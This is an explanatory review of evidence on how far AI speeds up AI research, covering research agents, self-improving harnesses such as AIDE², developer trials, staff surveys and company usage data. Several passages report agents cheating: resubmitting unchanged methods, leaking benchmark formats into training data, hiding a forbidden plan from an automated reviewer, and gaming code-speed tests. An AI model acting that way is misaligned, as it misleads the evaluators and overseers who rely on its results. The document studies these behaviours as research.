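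They also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. Human guidance may add little when a problem has a good measure of success and the agents can try many methods. But all the agents had read the same survey of earlier research, much of it human work, and they relied on it heavily, with 98% of their methods against sycophancy using the same basic technique.

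One part of the study comes close to recursive self-improvement, because Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The 65% score is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score directly. The audit also covers only those ten failures.

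Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent copied a benchmark's format into the training data or hid a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the 39 became a method that the study reports, but more skillful cheating could be harder to detect.

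### Choosing what to do next

In these experiments, people chose the problem and decided what counted as success. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to make such choices well, including smaller ones such as which experiment to try next or when to give up on an approach.

Anthropic tested models on the smaller decisions using its researchers' real sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour while investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

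The 64% comes from a test that used only moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so it does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with these two scores would win about 42% of the time. The real mix is unknown, and many decisions probably belong to neither group.

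The 127 strong moves also served as a check on the judge. A Claude judge biased toward other Claudes' suggestions would have preferred them here too. Knowing the outcome may still have made the judge too harsh on the detours and too generous to the strong moves. The improvement between models, about 17 more wins out of 129, is more informative than either percentage because every model faced the same moments.

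*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined the larger decision of which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% for revised judgements made with strong confidence, and to 77% for the final 92 pairs of proposals, in which the scores differed by at least two points.

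The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Each model's margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When two proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

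Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The test has only 92 pairs, so it is hard to tell which models are better at this kind of judgement. The people and models may also have had to judge too quickly. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger test, first compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based only on literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The six models often chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Because a proposal could differ from every published paper by being better, the study also used expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from AI. They rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers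 on expected success, and the proposals that matched no human paper did worst.

### Systems that improve their own research process

AI can also work on the tools used for research. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a population of programs, has language models propose changes and builds on the versions that score best. It has produced faster code for AI chips, but people designed its search procedure. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the results. Unlike Schmidhuber's theoretical machine, it tests its changes instead of proving they will help. It uses performance on ordinary programming tasks as a stand-in for skill at improving itself.

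*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured performance on AI research tasks. Its system, AIDE², improves an agent's harness without changing the underlying model. The harness is the code around the model that controls what the model tries next, what it remembers and how it checks results.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model to reach a high score, and keeps trying solutions until it has spent a fixed budget. Its grade is the average quality of its solutions on data it never sees. In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions of the research agent and proposes a rewrite. If the rewrite gets the highest grade so far, AIDE² keeps it and starts the next rewrite from that version. Because the budget never changes, a higher grade means more progress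 per dollar.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and AIDE² accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that engineers at Weco AI, the company behind the study, had developed over two years.

The original agent always built on its best solution so far. The final version spreads its attempts over five strategies, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also works from a short summary instead of the full history of its attempts. By the end of a typical task, this made its prompts 7 to about 50 times smaller, which leaves more of the budget for new attempts.

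The researchers tested the agents on four other benchmarks to check that the gains weren't specific to the tasks used for grading. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Agent | Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | Research code (FML-Bench) | Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| After step 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
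| After step 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Weco's human-designed agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

The gains carried over, even to weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the grading tasks. But later rounds gained less than earlier ones. AIDE² accepted five rewrites in the first 47 steps and two in the remaining 52. By step 47, the agent had made about 70% of its final gain on the programming contests, and its gains on the other three benchmarks were close to or above their final levels. This suggests diminishing returns, although one run is weak evidence. Two further runs also produced improvements, with two and four accepted rewrites.

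The agent got better at research during the main run, but Weco's human-designed agent proposed all the rewrites. An intelligence explosion would require the improved agent to be better at making further improvements too. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with what they call an ignition test. They put the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps and compared these with three runs under Weco's agent, all starting from the same inner agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 under the step-47 agent and 0.782 under Weco's, a negligible difference. The step-47 agent seemed to reach that level in about half as many steps, but the results varied too much between runs to draw a conclusion, and more runs would have been too expensive.

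The improved agents also gamed their tests less. On one set of tasks, an agent had to write faster code for AI chips. The researchers counted it as cheating if the code looked faster in a separate test but lost more than half of that gain, or crashed, when used to train a model. The cheating rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, although AIDE² never selected agents for cheating less.

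### A contest on well-optimised code

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the shortest time on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Some of their ideas, including a method for adjusting a model during training called Muon, have spread to frontier-scale models.

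METR (2026) rated the originality of every record, from shallow changes, such as updating a software library, to breakthroughs, such as Muon. Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated all four shallow or moderate. One agent found that the code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

Four examples are too few to show that agents lack deeper ideas, especially since these records look much like a random sample of recent human ones. Shallow ideas also matter, since shallow and moderate changes together account for about a 21-fold speed-up out of the 31-fold total. It is unclear how much people directed the agents or how many attempts failed, because the record contains only successes.

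METR removed some of this uncertainty by running agents on the contest itself. Six models started from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds, and each had a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains of two older models disappeared when METR retested them. These gains are much smaller than the 52-fold gain in Anthropic's test, mainly because people had already removed most of the waste.

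Interviews with two leading contributors suggest that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% gain. METR uses this estimate to calculate an expenditure horizon, the budget below which an agent would make more progress than people and above which it would make less. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human labour. If a 1% gain takes only $1,000 of labour, both horizons fall below $200, and if it takes $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

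The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR also thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments. A better set-up would achieve the same gains for less money, but METR doubts the gains would be much larger.

Newer models do better. The AI company Prime Intellect ran a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Opus 4.8 closed 39% of that gap, Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. But these agents started well behind the human record, so they could make progress by finding improvements that people had already made, whereas METR's agents started from a recent record and had to find new ones.

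### From a score to a company's pace

The experiments show what AI systems can do when someone can grade the outcome. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls such work "number-go-up tasks" and argues that people can hand it to AI but must still decide which numbers are worth raising. Grading time also matters. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so research on them would give much slower feedback.

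Some research cannot be graded reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems could produce convincing safety research containing systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. A company would then have more research but false confidence in its conclusions.

None of these tests measures how fast a whole company's research progresses. Estimating that would require knowing how much of the company's work resembles the test, how much compute the agents need and which other steps slow them down. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence on InnovationEval, an Epoch AI benchmark, that AI cannot yet do this. But agents in a company work alongside people, and METR expects that people who use agents well could outperform either working alone.

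## Trials and surveys of how much faster people work with AI

People at AI companies still do much of their research alongside AI tools, so it matters how much the tools help. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the factor by which AI raises a person's output or speed, so an uplift of 2 means getting twice as much done in the same time. Estimates range from slightly below 1, in a trial of early-2025 tools, to about 12, in an informal poll of Anthropic staff in October 2026. The models improved a great deal between those dates, but the methods also differ, and a trial is much less likely than a poll to give a misleading result.

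### Why researchers randomise

Researchers can't directly measure how much AI speeds up a person on a task, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is unreliable, because keen users may be faster anyway and may save AI for the tasks that suit it. A randomised trial randomly assigns which tasks or people get AI. With enough tasks or people, the two groups are about equal in difficulty or skill, so a clear difference in average time must come from AI.

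The results also depend on what a study measures. Earlier field studies found that AI increased the number of lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by 14–51%. All of these can rise without developers getting more done, because AI may write wordier code and a developer can split one change into several. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task, but the task may suit AI unusually well. In one experiment that found a 56% speed-up, developers built a very basic web server, and models have probably trained on a lot of similar code.

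*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that dealt with both problems. Developers chose real tasks from their own projects and defined each one before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The outcome was how long each task took.

### The early-2025 trial

Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The developers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a coin flip then determined whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The time recorded for each task included any corrections that reviewers asked for.

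The effect of AI was

average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden − 1

and it came out at +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The tools had slowed the developers down. Beforehand, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

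Since the developers were free to ignore the tools, the slowdown means that they often used AI when it slowed them down. They may have misjudged its effect on their speed or found the work less tiring with it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, many of them specific to the setting. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew the code well. In a later test on 18 real tasks from two large projects, METR (2025) found that agents from the same period often wrote code that worked but couldn't be used until someone spent time fixing gaps in its tests, poor formatting or low quality.

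A trial of 16 open-source developers using early-2025 models is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up work at an AI company in late 2026. Its more relevant finding is that the developers' beliefs about how much AI sped them up differed from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points, because most later estimates rely on such beliefs.

### The follow-up, and the people who stayed away

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The table gives the results of both trials, with the change in time also converted into uplift for comparison with the surveys.

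| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The later results suggest that AI had begun to help, although both of their intervals include no effect. METR (2026) advises against taking these results at face value, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers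 even less willing to take part.

If developers keep even a few tasks out of a trial, it can miss a large effect. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR argues that the bias is limited because the problem seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. That is reassuring only if the gains are spread fairly evenly, and the developers' comments suggest that they are not.

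Other problems were less serious. Developers sometimes abandoned a task after learning that they would have to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. Those who ran several agents at once had trouble estimating how long each task took, since they did other work while they waited. METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds and that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much more.

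### What people report about themselves

Surveys are cheaper than trials, and nobody has to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent thought AI had made their work three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more *valuable* respondents' work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

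One value question was how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. Answers to the different questions agreed moderately well, but consistent answers could still be wrong. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 times. At about that time, the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up by a similar amount, but the trial measured a slowdown.

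METR examined the responses of the seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others gave accounts that did not fit what METR knew the tools could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that this increased the quantity of work more than its value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge. METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

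In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 members of its research teams, the people whose uplift matters most for recursive self-improvement. They estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have with no AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, the figure Cunningham and colleagues used in their rough calculation. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded work they did only because AI made it easy. Anthropic still expects the true figure was "somewhat lower", partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about such details.

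*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives one demanding definition of a fourfold uplift. Under it, Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood Research considers an uplift this large very unlikely. METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers from Anthropic's code output that uplift is above 2, though some colleagues disagree.

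By October 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting much larger speedups. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji reactions on how much faster the company's most capable internal model made them at their own work. The average was about 12 times, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an account of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The average is close to the roughly tenfold uplift that Cotra (2026) infers in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* from the company's overall rate of progress.

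The March and October figures don't show that uplift tripled. The March figure is a median and the October figure an average, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine people vote for 5 and one votes for 75, the median is 5 but the average is 12. A survey of heavy users for Claude Opus 4.5 had a smaller gap, with wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, noting a median of 2 and a mean above 3. The March question was also limited to projects that people would have done anyway, while the October polls concerned speed without that restriction. Slack reactions are visible to colleagues, so early votes can influence later ones.

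### Speed, value and the missing comparison

People who work with AI change what they work on, so an estimate of their speed-up can be far larger than the gain in the value of their work. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week making a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI doesn't speed up the other 90%. Without AI, the same work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, which implies a speed-up of 3.9 times. But the academic would never have made the website without AI, and it may add little to the research.

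The same problem affects ordinary coding. Suppose a researcher now spends four hours a day coding with AI, at four times the old speed, and four hours in meetings. That day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the speed-up is 2.5 times. But suppose the researcher used to split an eight-hour day evenly between coding and meetings. That old day's work would take 1 + 4 = 5 hours with AI, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. The first figure is higher because it includes extra coding that the researcher didn't do before. The more valuable that extra coding is, the closer the true speed-up is to 2.5.

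Extra code may also be held up before it becomes a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. By the time autonomous coding agents were in use, the tools had raised the number of saved code changes by a cumulative 180%, but the gains shrank sharply at each stage closer to final output. Matching provides weaker evidence than random assignment because people choose when to adopt a tool, but it gives the study a comparison group, which the staff polls lack.

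Poll respondents have to imagine how fast they would work without AI, which gets harder as they forget what that was like. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. Respondents' estimates can be too low as well as too high. They might overlook valuable work that they could never have attempted without AI, or take for granted help that they now use all day.

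There is no agreed way to correct later surveys for the error that METR measured in 2025. The developers in that study believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, when they were actually 0.84 times as fast with it, so they overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold figure by 1.5 gives about 2.7. Alternatively, a fourfold uplift means a 75% cut in time, and subtracting the developers' 39-point error in estimating time saved leaves a 36% cut, or an uplift of about 1.6. Both corrections assume that an error measured in 16 people with much weaker tools applies to researchers at Anthropic a year later. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure.

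METR recommends that AI companies define the question in terms of value and ask managers or staff who study productivity, who may give less biased answers about the whole workforce than individuals do about themselves. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. METR suggests attaching real stakes to such answers by asking what payment people would accept to lose access for a month, and then actually removing access for some of them.

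### The staff survey behind a risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

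METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects mainly to the answers employees could choose from. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have chosen the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. At the start of the survey, staff read that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level in Anthropic's safety policy. The table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

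Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant but did not contact the employees who had given the lowest answer, so the follow-up could only lower the result. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on anyone.

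METR asked for neutral wording, more respondents, details of how long each had used the model, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a way for respondents to give their own percentage. It also pointed out that ruling out full automation does not rule out a large acceleration. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported full automation.

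Staff probably overrate AI in the productivity polls, but the questions and the follow-up in this survey could have led them to underrate it. No single downward correction therefore works for everything AI company employees report.

### An upper bound from transcripts

Records of people's work with AI are a more objective starting point than memory. For METR (2026), Amy Deng collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026, produced by seven METR technical staff. She used a language model to estimate, from a condensed version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. She instructed the model to count failed tasks, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents as zero.

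Deng estimated the time people actually spent by adding up the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. Each period counted once, even if someone typed to several agents during it. The time saving was the first estimate divided by this one, so an engineer who spent two hours directing agents on eight hours' worth of work would score 4.

The seven people's scores ranged from about 1.5 to 13. Deng treats each score as a soft upper bound on that person's real uplift, for several reasons:

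- **Extra work.** For one person, tasks that they would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample.
- **Choice of tasks.** The transcripts leave out meetings and other work where people didn't use Claude Code.
- **Familiarity.** People usually work on things they know well, so they would have needed less time than a typical experienced engineer.
- **Errors by the model.** Its estimates were usually higher than people's own in a check against 34 human estimates, and typically differed from them by a factor of two or three.

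This upper limit could be too low, because someone might gain even more from AI in work that the transcripts don't cover, such as reading or writing. Deng thinks this is unlikely for these seven people. Epoch AI has applied similar reasoning to engineers who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and also treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved.

Because these scores are upper bounds, low ones are more informative. A score of 1.5 is good evidence that Claude Code was not doubling that person's output in January 2026, but a score of 13 is compatible with an uplift of either 2 or 10. The person with the highest score ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. This points to a weakness in METR's trials, which randomised one task at a time and so may have missed gains from running several agents together. However, the extra agents may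 have been doing mostly less important work.

### A trial inside an AI company

A company could still run a valid trial on itself, with some advantages that METR lacked. It can make taking part a normal duty, so that enthusiastic AI users don't drop out, and it can take tasks from existing plans before random assignment, so that nobody holds any back. The main obstacle is lost output. If uplift really is 4, a researcher without AI produces a quarter as much. Taking AI away from half the researchers for a month would reduce that month's output by 37.5%, while taking it away from a random tenth for a week would reduce that week's output by 7.5%.

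METR has suggested short, intense experiments, fixed tasks, and randomising people instead of tasks. A company could combine these by randomly assigning whole teams to work with or without AI, since teammates share code and help each other. Before the assignment, managers would list each team's goals and rate their value. Afterwards, reviewers who didn't know which teams had used AI would judge what each team had achieved. This design would measure the value of the work, and would let the teams with AI run as many agents as they like and reorganise their work around them.

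A less disruptive trial would compare a new model with the previous one. When an internal model is ready for staff, the company could give it to a random half of the teams a month before the rest, so nobody would lose a tool they already had. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a similar trial.

The effect of one new model is harder to measure than the effect of having AI at all, because it is smaller. Suppose a company has 20 teams, and that for unrelated reasons their results typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.65. An estimate from comparing ten teams with the other ten would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. If the trial found a fourfold uplift, the interval would run from about 2.5 to 6.4, which is narrow enough to settle whether the March poll was roughly right. If it found that a new model raised output by 20%, the interval would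 run from 0.75 to 1.9, and the company could not tell whether the model had raised or lowered output. To measure an effect that small, the company would have to repeat the trial over several models and pool the results, or adjust for how productive each team had been before.

Teams also affect one another. If the teams with the new model build tools that everyone uses, the other teams speed up too, and the trial underestimates the gain. The trial overestimates the gain if the teams with the new model use up the shared chips with extra experiments and slow the others down. When the whole company has the new model, every team competes for the same research compute, so a gain that was real for half the teams may shrink. To measure how much it shrinks, the company would also have to vary the teams' compute at random, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

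## What usage records inside Anthropic and OpenAI show

Anthropic and OpenAI can track their researchers' use of AI without relying on anyone's memory, because every merged line of code, agent session and experiment leaves a record. But these records mostly measure activity, which can grow far more than research progress does.

### Code at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

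This share is a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. An engineer who gets a function from Claude and spends an hour correcting it may save no time. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. One reader objected that good companies hold developers responsible for the quality of what they merge, which should keep worthless code out.

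Anthropic also measures how much code each engineer merges per day. The amount was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 8 times the 2024 level. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

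If engineers merge 8 times as much code and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024, but engineers are unlikely to be writing more by hand than they did then. Anthropic explains that its system for attributing code misses some of Claude's work, and that the remainder also includes code generated automatically by other tools.

Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would never have assigned someone to the job for that long, so it did not gain four years of research.

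Code volume has also grown rapidly outside AI companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion saved code changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate.

Human review of all this code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If review took a tenth of an engineer's time in 2024, reviewing eight times as much code at the same pace would take four-fifths of it. Anthropic now also has Claude automatically review every proposed change. The company estimates that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, but gives no figure for false alarms.

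### From eight times the code to an estimate of uplift

Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies about uplift across a researcher's whole job. The simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas formula:

research output = C^β · N^(1−β)

C is the amount of code a researcher produces, N is the amount of everything else, such as planning and analysis, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If N stays the same and C rises by a factor of M, uplift is M^β. Kwa assumes that M is 8 and that coding took half the time, so uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83. The figure of one half is only a rough median of what people Kwa asked found reasonable, but uplift exceeds 2 as long as coding took more than a third of the time.

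The Cobb-Douglas formula fixes how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with the more general formula that Davidson used for compute and labour, trying several values of σ, the elasticity of substitution. The table shows what an eightfold rise in code would imply for each value.

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
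|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When σ is low, researchers who can code faster soon need more of everything else, so they spend less of their time coding. They would merge eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects almost cancel when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, so it is partly luck that the answer for an eightfold increase depends so little on σ.

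The weak point is the 8-fold increase in code, because a line written in 2026 may be worth less than one written in 2024. AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 reduces the real increase from 8 times to about 4.4. Kwa also considers a version of the model in which AI speeds up important code much less than unimportant code. With both adjustments, uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08.

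Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa has not heard that the newer models are much wordier. The argument is reasonable, but code could still get longer if researchers become too busy to read it. Anthropic could test this by having a model delete every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code and comparing how much is left.

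A second objection is that researchers write code because it now takes little effort, even if the code hardly matters. At METR, for example, people have redone a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa's model partly allows for this, because in the model each extra piece of code adds less to research than the one before. But it also assumes that researchers divide their time to best advance research, and some may write more code because they enjoy working with agents.

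Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, researchers produce only about 2.5 times as much real code, which would imply an uplift of about 1.6 (the square root of 2.5). Rush's inputs are guesses too, and the dispute is mainly about facts that Anthropic could check in its own codebase.

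The count includes everyone at Anthropic who has merged any code in the past twelve months, so it covers teams building commercial products as well as those developing models. If most of the growth came from product teams, research sped up less than the calculation implies.

Kwa's estimate could also be too low, since it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the other half of the job 1.3 times as fast, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate.

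The company's research speeds up by less than its researchers do, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This result is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling. Under the same formula, tripling compute in a year would by itself make research about 1.6 times as fast.

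### Agent time and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes more about how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI work a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

The dollar figures are based on the prices outside customers pay, not on OpenAI's own costs. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, as much as many professionals earn. But if OpenAI halved its prices, the figure would halve with no change in how people work. The figures also measure how much AI people use, not what they accomplish, so a researcher whose agent fails five times before succeeding would have a higher figure than one whose agent succeeds at once.

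Spending has grown quickly. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Emberson for Epoch AI, estimates a recent growth rate that would produce an eightfold rise in three months. By November, the heaviest users were running up costs of as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If OpenAI's research output grew in proportion to spending, it would also rise eightfold every three months, which is hard to believe.

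OpenAI also adds up the time that agents spend running, counting eight hours as one agent-workday. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. That is almost 25 hours of running time, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work.

Popular AI (2026) notes in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the figure counts the time agents spend running, not discoveries, successful experiments or productivity. An agent can do in ten minutes what takes a person a day, or run all night and produce nothing useful. The true speed-up could therefore be more or less than 3.1 times.

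Counts of tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, have risen even more. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports increases over the same period of 56 times in research, 32 in customer support, 27 in engineering and 13 in legal. Much of the increase probably comes from the switch from chatbots to agents. Agents write long sequences of plans, commands and corrections to complete one request, so token counts have presumably risen more than the amount of work done.

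### What the agents do

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research, from deciding what to do to communicating the results. In January 2026, most of this output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

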